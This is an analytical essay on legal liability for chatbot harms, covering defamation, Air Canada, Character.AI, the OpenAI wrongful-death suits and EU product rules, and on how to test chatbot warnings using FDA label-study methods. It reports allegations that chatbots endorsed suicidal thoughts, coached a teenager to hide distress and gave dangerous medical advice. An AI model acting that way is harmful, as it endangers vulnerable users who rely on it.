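The ruling has not ended defamation claims over chatbots. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that on 24 July 2026 a Delaware judge, Meghan Adams, allowed the activist Robby Starbuck to continue his case against Google. He alleges that its Bard chatbot spread false accusations of sexual assault against him. Adams relied on ordinary defamation precedents and left the new questions about AI for later.

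Air Canada lost a case over its chatbot's advice even though the customer could have checked that advice. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot about bereavement fares. DWW's *BC Tribunal Finds Air Canada Liable for Inaccurate Advice* reports that the chatbot suggested he could claim the discount after travelling and linked to a page that contradicted this. In February 2024, the British Columbia Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims, found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation and awarded him about C$650 in damages.

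Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot told Moffatt. The tribunal took this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission" (quoted by Low, 2024, in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*). It also saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the airline's website against another. That reasoning is awkward for any business whose chatbot tells customers to verify its answers on the business's own pages.

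The case did not test a clear disclaimer. Air Canada referred to its fare terms but never gave the tribunal a copy. The law firm Lerners explains that, to find negligent misrepresentation, the tribunal had to accept that the airline owed Moffatt a duty of care, and that he relied on the answer and lost money because of it. A sentence under the answer telling him to confirm the rule before booking might have made his reliance less reasonable. A small claims decision also doesn't bind other courts.

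### Whether *Garcia* made the chatbot a product

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide after months of intense conversations with Character.AI characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway dismissed her claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress but allowed the others to proceed, including those for defective design and failure to warn.

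Conway held that Character.AI is a product to the extent that Garcia is suing over flaws in the app itself, not over the ideas its characters express. This supports the reading in Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) that the order treats the chatbot as a consumer product for claims about its design. Arnold & Porter, however, write that the question of whether the chatbot was a product "remained open".

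That limit matters because courts don't usually treat words and ideas as products. Garcia complained about sexual conversations and remarks about suicide, which are content. She also complained that the app did not confirm users' ages, gave its characters human mannerisms and offered no way to exclude indecent material, all of which Conway counted as design. A wrong drug dose is harder to classify because the harm comes from the words, but a missing check for drug interactions looks like a design choice.

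The order also came early in the case, when Conway had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true. She said only that she was not prepared to hold that the chatbot's output was speech "at this stage", although ArentFox Schiff describe the order as rejecting the free speech defence. Character.AI and Google settled in January 2026, so no jury decided any of these questions.

On the failure-to-warn claim, the defendants argued that Garcia had to show that she monitored her son's technology, used parental controls or routinely read software warnings. Conway knew of no authority that required a parent to plead a history of heeding warnings. It was enough at that stage for Garcia to allege that she would have stopped Sewell from using the app if she had known the danger.

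At a trial she would have needed evidence that a warning would have made a difference, and the complaint contains some. Sewell's parents had confiscated his phone and taken him to a therapist, who did not know about the app and blamed social media. Parents who do that would probably act on a specific warning about a chatbot. But Sewell found the phone and messaged the character just before he died, so the company could have argued that a warning would not have kept him off the app.

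### The cases that are still open

The parents of Adam Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025. Courthouse News reports seven claims, including wrongful death, negligence and failure to warn consumers. OpenAI's answer mostly concerns causation. The company says that Raine had suicidal thoughts for several years before he used ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide*, 2025). It also blames Raine's misuse of the platform (Kang, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide*, 2025).

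The 100 referrals are a better defense against the failure-to-warn claim than against the design claim. They suggest that another helpline message might not have saved him. But they also suggest that ChatGPT repeatedly responded to signs of danger while the conversations continued, and his parents can argue that a safer system would have done something else by then.

Winters filed his suit on 21 July 2026. He alleges that from June 2024 GPT-4o diagnosed him with dysautonomia, a disorder of the nerves that control functions such as heart rate, and drew up a recovery plan. It allegedly told him that his dizziness, unstable blood pressure and tender groin were not serious. On 13 July 2025 he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the arteries of the lungs. ArentFox Schiff report that his doctors attributed it to long immobility from following the chatbot's advice.

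His complaint states that safety disclaimers diminished over time. The measured fall in medical disclaimers supports this only indirectly, because it was between older and newer models, not between the start and end of a conversation. OpenAI's admission that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations is closer to what he describes. The chat logs should show whether the disclaimers faded for him. He will still have to prove that he would have gone to a doctor sooner if they had continued, and someone who trusted the chatbot for a year may have stopped noticing them.

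Besides warnings, Winters wants the court to order refusals to diagnose or treat, automatic termination of conversations in a medical emergency, and a pause of ChatGPT Health until independent auditors have examined it. Ending a conversation could itself be dangerous if the user doesn't yet understand that they need an ambulance.

His case has joined the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, a coordinated proceeding in San Francisco. MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) reports that in February 2026 Judge Stephen Murphy granted the request to coordinate twelve suits and paused them until a trial judge could be assigned. According to the National Law Review, the claimants allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and gave information about methods of self-harm. More families have sued since. Tech Justice Law (2026), which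 represents some of them, expects the suits it filed in October to join the proceeding, including one over the death of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old who had discussed philosophy with ChatGPT for three months.

In a related federal case, the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself, claims that OpenAI failed to warn of ChatGPT's risks. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that on 13 April Judge Seeborg let the case continue alongside a state suit over the mother's death. The ruling was procedural and did not decide whether the claim is sound. A notice addressed to Soelberg could not have warned his mother, and a notice to the shooter could not have warned the victims of the school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The victims' families are also suing OpenAI. According to Michigan Public,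 they allege that the company had flagged the shooter's account and did not tell the authorities. Only the chatbot's design and the company's own actions can protect people who never used the chatbot.

On 14 October 2026, eight states sued OpenAI separately in their own courts: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. The main charge is deception, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). The states accuse the company of making unfounded safety claims, especially to parents, and of falsely presenting ChatGPT as trustworthy and reliable. Florida had filed a similar suit in June.

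Deception claims are less difficult to prove in some respects, because a state enforcing consumer protection law generally doesn't have to show what a particular user would have done after a better warning. Disclaimers are also less useful against these claims, since the Federal Trade Commission has long held that fine print can qualify an advertising claim but can't correct a false one. If a court finds that OpenAI promised reliability, a clause in its terms telling users not to rely on ChatGPT may seem to contradict that promise more than it helps OpenAI's defence.

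Google also faces lawsuits over Gemini. In one, it has argued that a chatbot's changing outputs are not suitable targets for product liability, according to Law360's *Mealey's Artificial Intelligence* (2026). On 4 November 2026, another family sued over a 13-year-old girl's use of Gemini on a school laptop. EdTech Law Center's *Emma v. Google* (2026), which gives the family's lawyers' account, alleges that the chatbot helped her plan her suicide and coached her to hide her distress, and that neither her parents nor her school received an alert. The claims include failure to warn and a breach of California's companion chatbot law.

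As of early December 2026, no court appears to have decided whether a chatbot's warnings were adequate. On 1 December, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* (2026) reported that the San Francisco families were still learning whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible. Some harms may also fall outside product liability. Arnold & Porter cite a December 2025 decision in which a federal court ruled against gamblers who blamed an app for their addiction, because New York law requires a physical injury. Someone whose only harm is dependence on an AI companion could lose under New York law for the same reason.

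### The new European rules

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, explicitly counts software, including AI systems, as a product, a question American courts are still debating. Member states must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after that date. A 1985 directive still covers older products, but a substantial modification, including one made through a software update, can bring a product under the new rules. A chatbot released years ago could therefore be covered once it runs on a very different model.

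Under the directive, an injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the company was careless. There is no separate claim for failure to warn. Under Article 7, a product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect. The circumstances to consider include its labelling and instructions, its foreseeable use and the needs of its intended users. According to the directive's preamble, warnings can't by themselves make an otherwise defective product safe, and foreseeable use includes some misuse, such as that resulting from a lapse in concentration or the behaviour of children. OpenAI's argument that a teenager misused ChatGPT would be harder to make under that test.

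The directive also prevents companies from excluding or limiting their liability to an injured person by contract. A "use at your own risk" disclaimer has no effect on that person's claim, although a court can reduce the damages if the person was partly at fault.

Claimants also get help with proof. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume that its product was defective if it refuses. They can also presume causation when a product is defective and the damage is of a kind that the defect typically causes. Unlike a heeding presumption, this doesn't assume that anyone would have followed a warning. If a chatbot has no check for drug interactions and a user is poisoned by an interaction, her lawyer could argue that the missing check typically leads to such injuries.

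The directive covers medically recognised psychological harm, which could help people whose mental health suffers after they become dependent on a companion chatbot. It doesn't cover purely financial losses, so a European in Moffatt's position would need another kind of claim.

The law is least certain about bad advice. In *VI v. KRONE-Verlag* (2021), an Austrian newspaper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes, and a reader who did so had a toxic reaction. The EU's Court of Justice held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product under the 1985 directive. The new directive's preamble keeps the principle that information is not a product. A chatbot company could argue that its answers are like the horseradish column. Someone injured by following a chatbot's answer could reply that the newspaper only printed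 a columnist's advice, whereas the chatbot's software produced the answer itself. On that argument, a dangerous answer is a fault in how the software works.

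## How to test whether a warning protects

Courts judge a warning after somebody gets hurt, usually without knowing how many people a better warning would have stopped. A company can find out much earlier by testing its warnings. Regulators and standards bodies have tested medicine labels and safety signs for decades, and chatbot companies could adapt their methods.

### Six kinds of evidence

| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
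|---|---|---|
| Expert review | The warning is accurate and names a hazard, a consequence and an action | Whether users notice or understand it |
| Comprehension test | Readers can explain the message | Whether they would read it in daily use |
| Stated intentions | Readers accept the advice in principle | Whether they follow it |
| Observed checking | Users opened a source or asked a pharmacist | Whether the check exposed the error |
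| Observed reliance on right and wrong answers | The warning changed decisions for the better | Whether those decisions prevented injuries |
| Harm | Fewer people got hurt | Which step made the difference |

Tests lower in the table give stronger evidence of protection but cost more. The cheap tests are good for rejecting bad warnings. If half of all readers misunderstand a notice, there is no point in paying for a trial to see whether it prevents injuries. But a warning that passes a cheap test may still fail to protect users.

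Experts can be wrong even about simple messages. A committee of specialists chose the symbols for common hazards in the first American standard for safety symbols, published in 1991. According to ANSI's *Criteria for Safety Symbols* (2011), a later edition of the standard, the committee later found that some had not passed the required recognition test. It replaced or deleted these and moved borderline ones to an annex.

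Companies already collect satisfaction and confidence ratings, but Blanchard and colleagues consider these poor substitutes for measuring appropriate reliance. They suggest looking at what users do, such as whether they consult a source or revise an answer.

Counting injuries is the most direct test, but it requires a very large study. If wrong answers seriously injure one user in 10,000, a study of 500 people will probably record no serious injuries whether or not the warning works.

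### Pass marks for safety symbols

The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) requires that 85% of people tested recognise what a symbol means. The *Symbol Comprehension Testing Protocol*, from the International Institute for Information Design (IIID), cites a draft of the standard that also allowed at most 5% "critical confusions", meaning dangerous misreadings. IIID accepts these limits as a guideline but warns that some messages are very unlikely to meet them.

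ANSI discourages multiple-choice tests of warning symbols, because a short list of answers makes guessing easier. It prefers that testers show people where the symbol would appear and ask what it means. Testers can also ask what might happen to someone who ignored it.

ISO's *Graphical symbols* (2001), an older version of standard 9186 from the International Organization for Standardization, starts with a simpler step. At least 50 people in each of two countries look at several designs and estimate what percentage of the population would understand each one. If no design scores well enough, the standard requires asking people in at least three countries what the best ones mean. The current edition, ISO's *Graphical symbols* (2014), measures what proportion of people understand a symbol.

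Researchers who use the international standards apply a lower pass mark of about 67%. *Pictograms for safer medication handling by health care workers* attributes it to ISO 9186, and *Safety sign comprehension of fiberboard industry employees* attributes it to a related standard, ISO 3864. In the fibreboard study, employees chose the meanings of 22 safety signs from lists. Thirteen signs reached 67%, but only five exceeded 85%. Only 35% of the workers recognised the sign for an overhead obstacle, while 39% thought it warned of falling objects, a mistake that might lead them to put on a helmet but not to duck.

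A company could run the same kind of test on "ChatGPT can make mistakes" by showing the notice under an answer about two medicines, then asking people what might go wrong and what they should do. Someone who replied that the chatbot might misspell a drug's name would fail. Taking "Check important info" to mean that the chatbot had already checked the information would count as a critical confusion.

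Even a perfect score on a comprehension test would be weak evidence that a warning protects people. ISO cautions that its method "in no way ensures" that people will comply with a warning once they understand it. It adds that compliance requires motivation, and that a sign is not an easy alternative to supervision, physical barriers or education.

### How the FDA tests medicine labels

People can buy a non-prescription drug without talking to a doctor, so the label has to contain all the information they need to use it safely. The FDA may therefore ask a manufacturer for three kinds of study, defined in its *Annual Reportable Labeling Changes for NDAs and ANDAs for Nonprescription Drug Products* (2024). Label comprehension studies test whether people understand the label's main messages. Self-selection studies test whether they can correctly decide if the drug is suitable for them. Actual-use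 studies record what they do with the drug after buying it.

FDA's *Label Comprehension Studies for Nonprescription Drug Products* (2010) recommends that companies choose the most important messages in advance and set a comprehension target for each, with higher targets for messages that matter more medically. The lower end of the 95% confidence interval has to exceed the target, so a small study with a lucky result just above the target will usually fail.

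When the FDA tested a label for naloxone, which reverses opioid overdoses, 641 of 710 people (90.3%) understood that they should call 911 immediately. The message still missed its 90% target, because the lower end of the confidence interval had to reach 90% and the interval ran from 87.9% to 92.4%. With that many participants, slightly more than 92% would have had to understand the message. *Label comprehension study for a proposed over-the-counter progestin-only pill* (2025) applied the same 90% target to 14 messages about the contraceptive Opill, in interviews with 703 people.

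The FDA also recommends including enough people with low literacy in the sample, and testing participants' literacy instead of guessing it from their education. It warns against offering "talk to a doctor" as a multiple-choice answer, because people who don't know the answer may pick it as the responsible thing to say. A chatbot company that tested "This is not medical advice" with such a question could overestimate how many people understood the warning.

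Companies should not use comprehension studies to ask people what they intend to do. The FDA says that comprehension data don't predict behaviour, and that companies that want to know how people will behave should run an actual-use study.

The cholesterol drug lovastatin shows how large the gap can be between understanding a warning and applying it correctly. *The Effectiveness of Nonprescription Drug Labels in the United States* (Catlin and Brass, 2018) reports that about 90% of people understood each of the drug's main warnings. But when FDA reviewers examined an actual-use study, they found that only 3 of the 209 people who thought they could start the drug at once met every criterion for age, cholesterol level, risk factors, medical history, pregnancy and other medicines.

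Small misunderstandings alone can't explain that result. If 90% of people got each of six criteria right independently, 53% would get all six right (0.9⁶). But to apply the label, people also had to know facts about themselves, such as their cholesterol level, and combine them correctly. Similarly, a chatbot user may understand that "some medicines interact" without knowing that one of her own tablets contains verapamil.

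People did better with omeprazole, a heartburn drug. In the comprehension study, 95% understood the dose, but in the actual-use study, 19% failed at least one of the six criteria for choosing the drug and 21% did not take it as directed. Catlin and Brass consider even actual-use results somewhat idealised, because people who know they are in a study may follow the label more carefully.

Self-reports can also be unreliable. HBW Insight reports that about a third of participants in Opill's actual-use trial recorded "improbable dosing" in their online diaries, and the company could not fully explain why. Researchers who ask users whether they followed a chatbot's advice should expect some unreliable answers and check them against other records where they can.

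### When a label is not enough

In December 2024, the FDA's *Nonprescription Drug Product with an Additional Condition for Nonprescription Use* created a way to sell drugs without a prescription when people could not use them safely with a label alone. Customers must first complete an extra step, such as a questionnaire. The company needs evidence that the step is necessary and evidence of how it affects whether people choose or use the drug correctly. As of July 2026, the FDA had approved no drug under the rule.

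A study of a statin, another cholesterol drug, suggests why an extra step might work where a label fails. Over six months, 1,196 people entered their cholesterol values, blood pressure and medicines into a web application, which gave one of three results: use the drug, ask a doctor, or don't use it. For 90.7% of participants, the first result they received agreed with a clinician's assessment. The comparison with lovastatin is rough, since the studies used different standards and only 4% of these participants had limited literacy. But the software combined the facts for them, which people reading the lovastatin label found difficult to do themselves.

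A chatbot could likewise ask which medicines a user takes before it answers a question about Paxlovid. If regulators borrowed the FDA's approach, a company would have to show that a notice was enough before relying on one alone.

They could also borrow its rules on reporting failures. A drug company must report a failure of the extra step to the FDA within 15 days of having the basic facts, and describe how it responded. Failures include customers getting the drug without completing the step, and customers completing it but being unable to get the drug. Under an equivalent rule, chatbot companies would have to look for both dangerous answers that appeared without their warnings and safe answers that the system wrongly withheld.

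### Weighing errors against good advice

FDA's *Self-Selection Studies for Nonprescription Drug Products* (2013) sorts decisions into four groups by whether the drug suits the person and whether the person chooses it. The same method works for chatbot answers, which can be right or wrong and which users can follow or ignore.

As an invented example, suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers and 900 are right. A warning cuts users' reliance on the wrong answers from 60% to 50%, but it also cuts their reliance on the right ones from 80% to 74%.

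| | Without the warning | With the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers followed | 720 | 666 |
| Right answers not followed | 180 | 234 |
| Wrong answers followed | 60 | 50 |
| Wrong answers not followed | 40 | 50 |
| Share of all decisions that were correct | 76.0% | 71.6% |
| Share of followed answers that were right | 92.3% | 93.0% |
| Share of wrong answers rejected | 40% | 50% |

The warning prevents 10 harmful actions but also 54 useful ones, so it is worthwhile only if the average harm is more than 5.4 times as large as the average benefit. A ratio that high is plausible for dangerous drug combinations but unlikely for restaurant tips.

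The choice of measure could determine whether a warning appears to work. A company that published only the share of wrong answers rejected could report an improvement from 40% to 50%, while a critic could point out that users made fewer correct decisions overall. The FDA lets drug companies choose among these three measures according to the main safety concern, but asks them to choose before the study starts. For chatbots, it would be better to publish all four counts so that readers can decide how much each one matters.

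The break-even point depends heavily on how often the chatbot is wrong. If the chatbot were right 99% of the time and the warning had the same effects on reliance, the warning would prevent 59 useful actions for every harmful one. If the company instead showed the warning only on 100 risky answers, half of them wrong, it would prevent five harmful actions and three useful ones. This is a strong argument for targeted warnings, even though a targeted warning in this example is no more persuasive than a general one.

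Researchers have to record the user's final decision, after any checking. Someone who calls a pharmacist to check the AI's correct answer and then follows it has spent ten extra minutes but still benefits from the advice. A study that recorded only the user's first reaction would count the advice as rejected and make the warning look worse than it was.

### How many people a trial needs

Researchers commonly plan a trial to have an 80% chance of detecting a real effect (80% power), and accept a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is none. For two equal groups, the number of people needed in each is about

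7.85 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the rates expected without and with the warning. The 7.85 comes from the chosen power and false-alarm rate.

A trial needs about 1,250 people per group to detect a fall in harmful reliance from 30% to 25%. A university can recruit that many for a laboratory study in which everyone gets a wrong answer. In a live product, researchers should not plant wrong answers, so they have to wait for the chatbot to make mistakes. If it is wrong 10% of the time and each person contributes one answer, they need about 12,500 people per group.

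A trial that measures injuries needs far more people. To detect a drop in the injury rate from 1.0 to 0.8 per 10,000 people, it would need about 3.5 million people in each group, or 7 million in all. The result would still depend on a few hundred injuries, roughly 350 in one group and 280 in the other.

Only the companies that run chatbots can randomly assign 7 million users to different warnings. But they have a conflict of interest, particularly if an effective warning makes people use the product less. They also can't see most injuries, because chat logs don't show what happens after the user closes the window, and hospitals hold the medical records.

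A regulator could deal with both problems by requiring companies to give outside auditors access to their data. The auditors would need to know who was assigned to each version, whether the warning appeared, and what happened next. For users who agreed, a trusted third party could link this data to hospital or pharmacy records without giving either side the other's files. Auditors could do most of the work inside the company's systems and publish only totals, so the company would not have to hand over millions of private conversations. The company should register its trial plan in advance and publish the result even if the warning fails. California's SB 1119, the 2026 law on children's use of companion chatbots, will require operators to undergo independent audits, and such trials would let the auditors examine whether a warning works, not just how it is worded.

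### What a convincing trial would look like

Suppose a company wants to know whether a specific warning protects people who ask its chatbot about medicines. It could randomly assign consenting adults to one of four versions of the live product. The first would have only the usual accuracy notice. The second would add a specific warning beside risky answers. The third would check answers against a database of drug interactions and correct them, and the fourth would do both.

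The database check matters because a warning can work better than the usual notice and still be worse than a fix the company could have made. A version with both would also show whether the warning adds anything once the check has removed most of the errors.

The trial should run for at least six to eight weeks, with results broken down by week. A one-afternoon test would have missed the habituation that Vance and colleagues saw over three weeks in their app experiment.

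The company should set the smallest worthwhile effect before it collects any data, as *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* did. For the medicine trial, this might be a five-point fall in reliance on wrong answers, with a fall of no more than two points in reliance on right ones. With 12,500 answers per group, about 11,250 would be right. That is enough to test the two-point limit, which takes about 6,300 right answers per group if the warning does not reduce reliance on them.

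The plan also needs a rule for concluding that a warning doesn't work. As in the sycophancy experiment, the company should conclude this only if the confidence interval excludes the smallest worthwhile improvement, here five points. If the warning has no effect, a test with about 1,300 wrong answers per group would have an 80% chance of reaching that conclusion. If one answer in ten is wrong and each person gets one answer, that requires about 13,000 people per group. Ruling out a two-point improvement would require about 82,000 people per group.

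Pharmacists who don't know which version a user saw should judge whether each answer was right. A few days later, researchers could ask users what they did and check some of the replies against pharmacy records.

Researchers also have to check that the warning appeared. They could use test accounts to ask the same dangerous question at the start of a conversation, after 50 messages and after 200, and repeat the test whenever the company updates the model. The main analysis should include everyone assigned to the warning, even if it never appeared for them, because a warning that disappears in long conversations protects fewer people. Publishing how often the warning appeared would also let readers tell whether users ignored it or never saw it.

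A trial needs to include enough of the people most at risk to report their results separately. For warnings about medicines, these include people who take many drugs, read poorly or have no regular doctor. A trial of reminders on companion chatbots would need lonely and distressed users, although researchers often exclude them for their own protection. Researchers would have to monitor these users' distress throughout, let independent reviewers stop the trial early, and get human help to anyone in acute danger, whichever version of the chatbot they were using.

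Studies from 2025 and 2026 show that parts of such a test are practical. The sycophancy experiment set its criteria in advance but lasted for only one conversation. The trial that compared versions of ChatGPT ran for 28 days. OpenAI's figure for teenagers who stopped chatting after a break reminder is harder to interpret because it has no comparison group. The company could create one by withholding the reminder from a few per cent of users, chosen at random, for a month.

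### Testing warnings that go to someone else

If the warning goes to a doctor or a parent, the trial has to follow both that person and the user. The share of users in danger who got help because of the alerts is a much more useful measure than the number of alerts a company sent, though that number is easy to count.

To test alerts to parents, researchers would start with all the teenagers at risk, including those with no linked account. They would record how many parents received an alert, how soon they opened it, and whether they talked to their child or locked up the medicines. Some months later, they would also have to ask the teenagers whether they had got help and whether they now hid more from their parents or from the chatbot. Families who received a false alarm need the same follow-up, because they may be the ones harmed. A fair test would compare the alerts with a system that connects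 the teenager directly to a crisis counsellor.

For clinicians, the useful measures are how many wrong suggestions they reject and how many right ones they keep. Researchers can plant errors in simulated cases without harming anyone, but they also need to know what real patients received. The studies of cisapride, for example, measured how many people were taking the drug when they should not have been, which is far more informative than how many doctors remembered the warning letter.

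Trials need more people when the warning goes to an intermediary, such as a doctor. A doctor who sees a warning for one patient will remember it with the next, so researchers have to assign whole practices or doctors to a version rather than individual patients. Patients of the same doctor also tend to get similar treatment, so each additional patient adds less information. Suppose each doctor treats 50 patients in the trial and the correlation between patients of the same doctor is 0.05. The trial then needs 3.45 times as many patients (1 + 49 × 0.05), or about 4,300 per group instead of 1,250.

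### Cost, ethics and changing models

Judging the answers would be the expensive part of the medicine trial. With 12,500 answers in each of two groups, at five minutes per answer, it would take about 2,100 hours. At an assumed $100 an hour, that would cost roughly $210,000, or twice as much for all four versions. This is a small expense for a company with hundreds of millions of users but a serious one for a start-up. Small companies could run comprehension tests and rely on published trials of similar warnings, if those trials involved similar users and products.

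Withholding a new warning from half of the participants can be justified, because they would keep the protection that everybody has today and nobody knows yet whether the new warning is better. It might frighten people away from good advice or distract them from a more important notice. Companies already change their products for millions of people without measuring whether anyone is worse off, which exposes users to the same uncertainty without producing any evidence. If a warning is very likely to prevent serious injuries, a company could give it to everyone within a few weeks but randomise who gets it first.

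Consent is a harder problem for a trial with 7 million people. If the trial compares two wordings of a notice, an ethics committee might accept a public announcement and an easy way to opt out. Linking someone's chats to their medical records is far more intrusive and should require individual permission. People who give permission may be more trusting or more careful than others, so researchers would have to report how they differ.

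Models change so quickly that the product tested in a trial may be gone by the time the results appear. Some of the results will still apply to later models, because people's tendency to ignore familiar notices or avoid tedious checks doesn't change with each release. If only the error rate changes, the company can put the new rate into the trade-off calculation without repeating the trial. A change in how the chatbot writes is more serious, because a warning that used to work could fail if wrong answers become more convincing.

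The FDA has a similar problem with drug labels, which companies often revise. Its draft guidance lets companies correct a spelling mistake or a phone number and mention it in their next annual report. The FDA treats changes more strictly if they could affect how people understand the label or choose the drug, and it cautions that several small changes can together have that effect. A chatbot company could apply the same principle by running automated delivery tests after every update and repeating the trial with users after a major change to the warning or the model. It could also keep a small random group of users on the earlier warning to help it notice if the new one stopped working.
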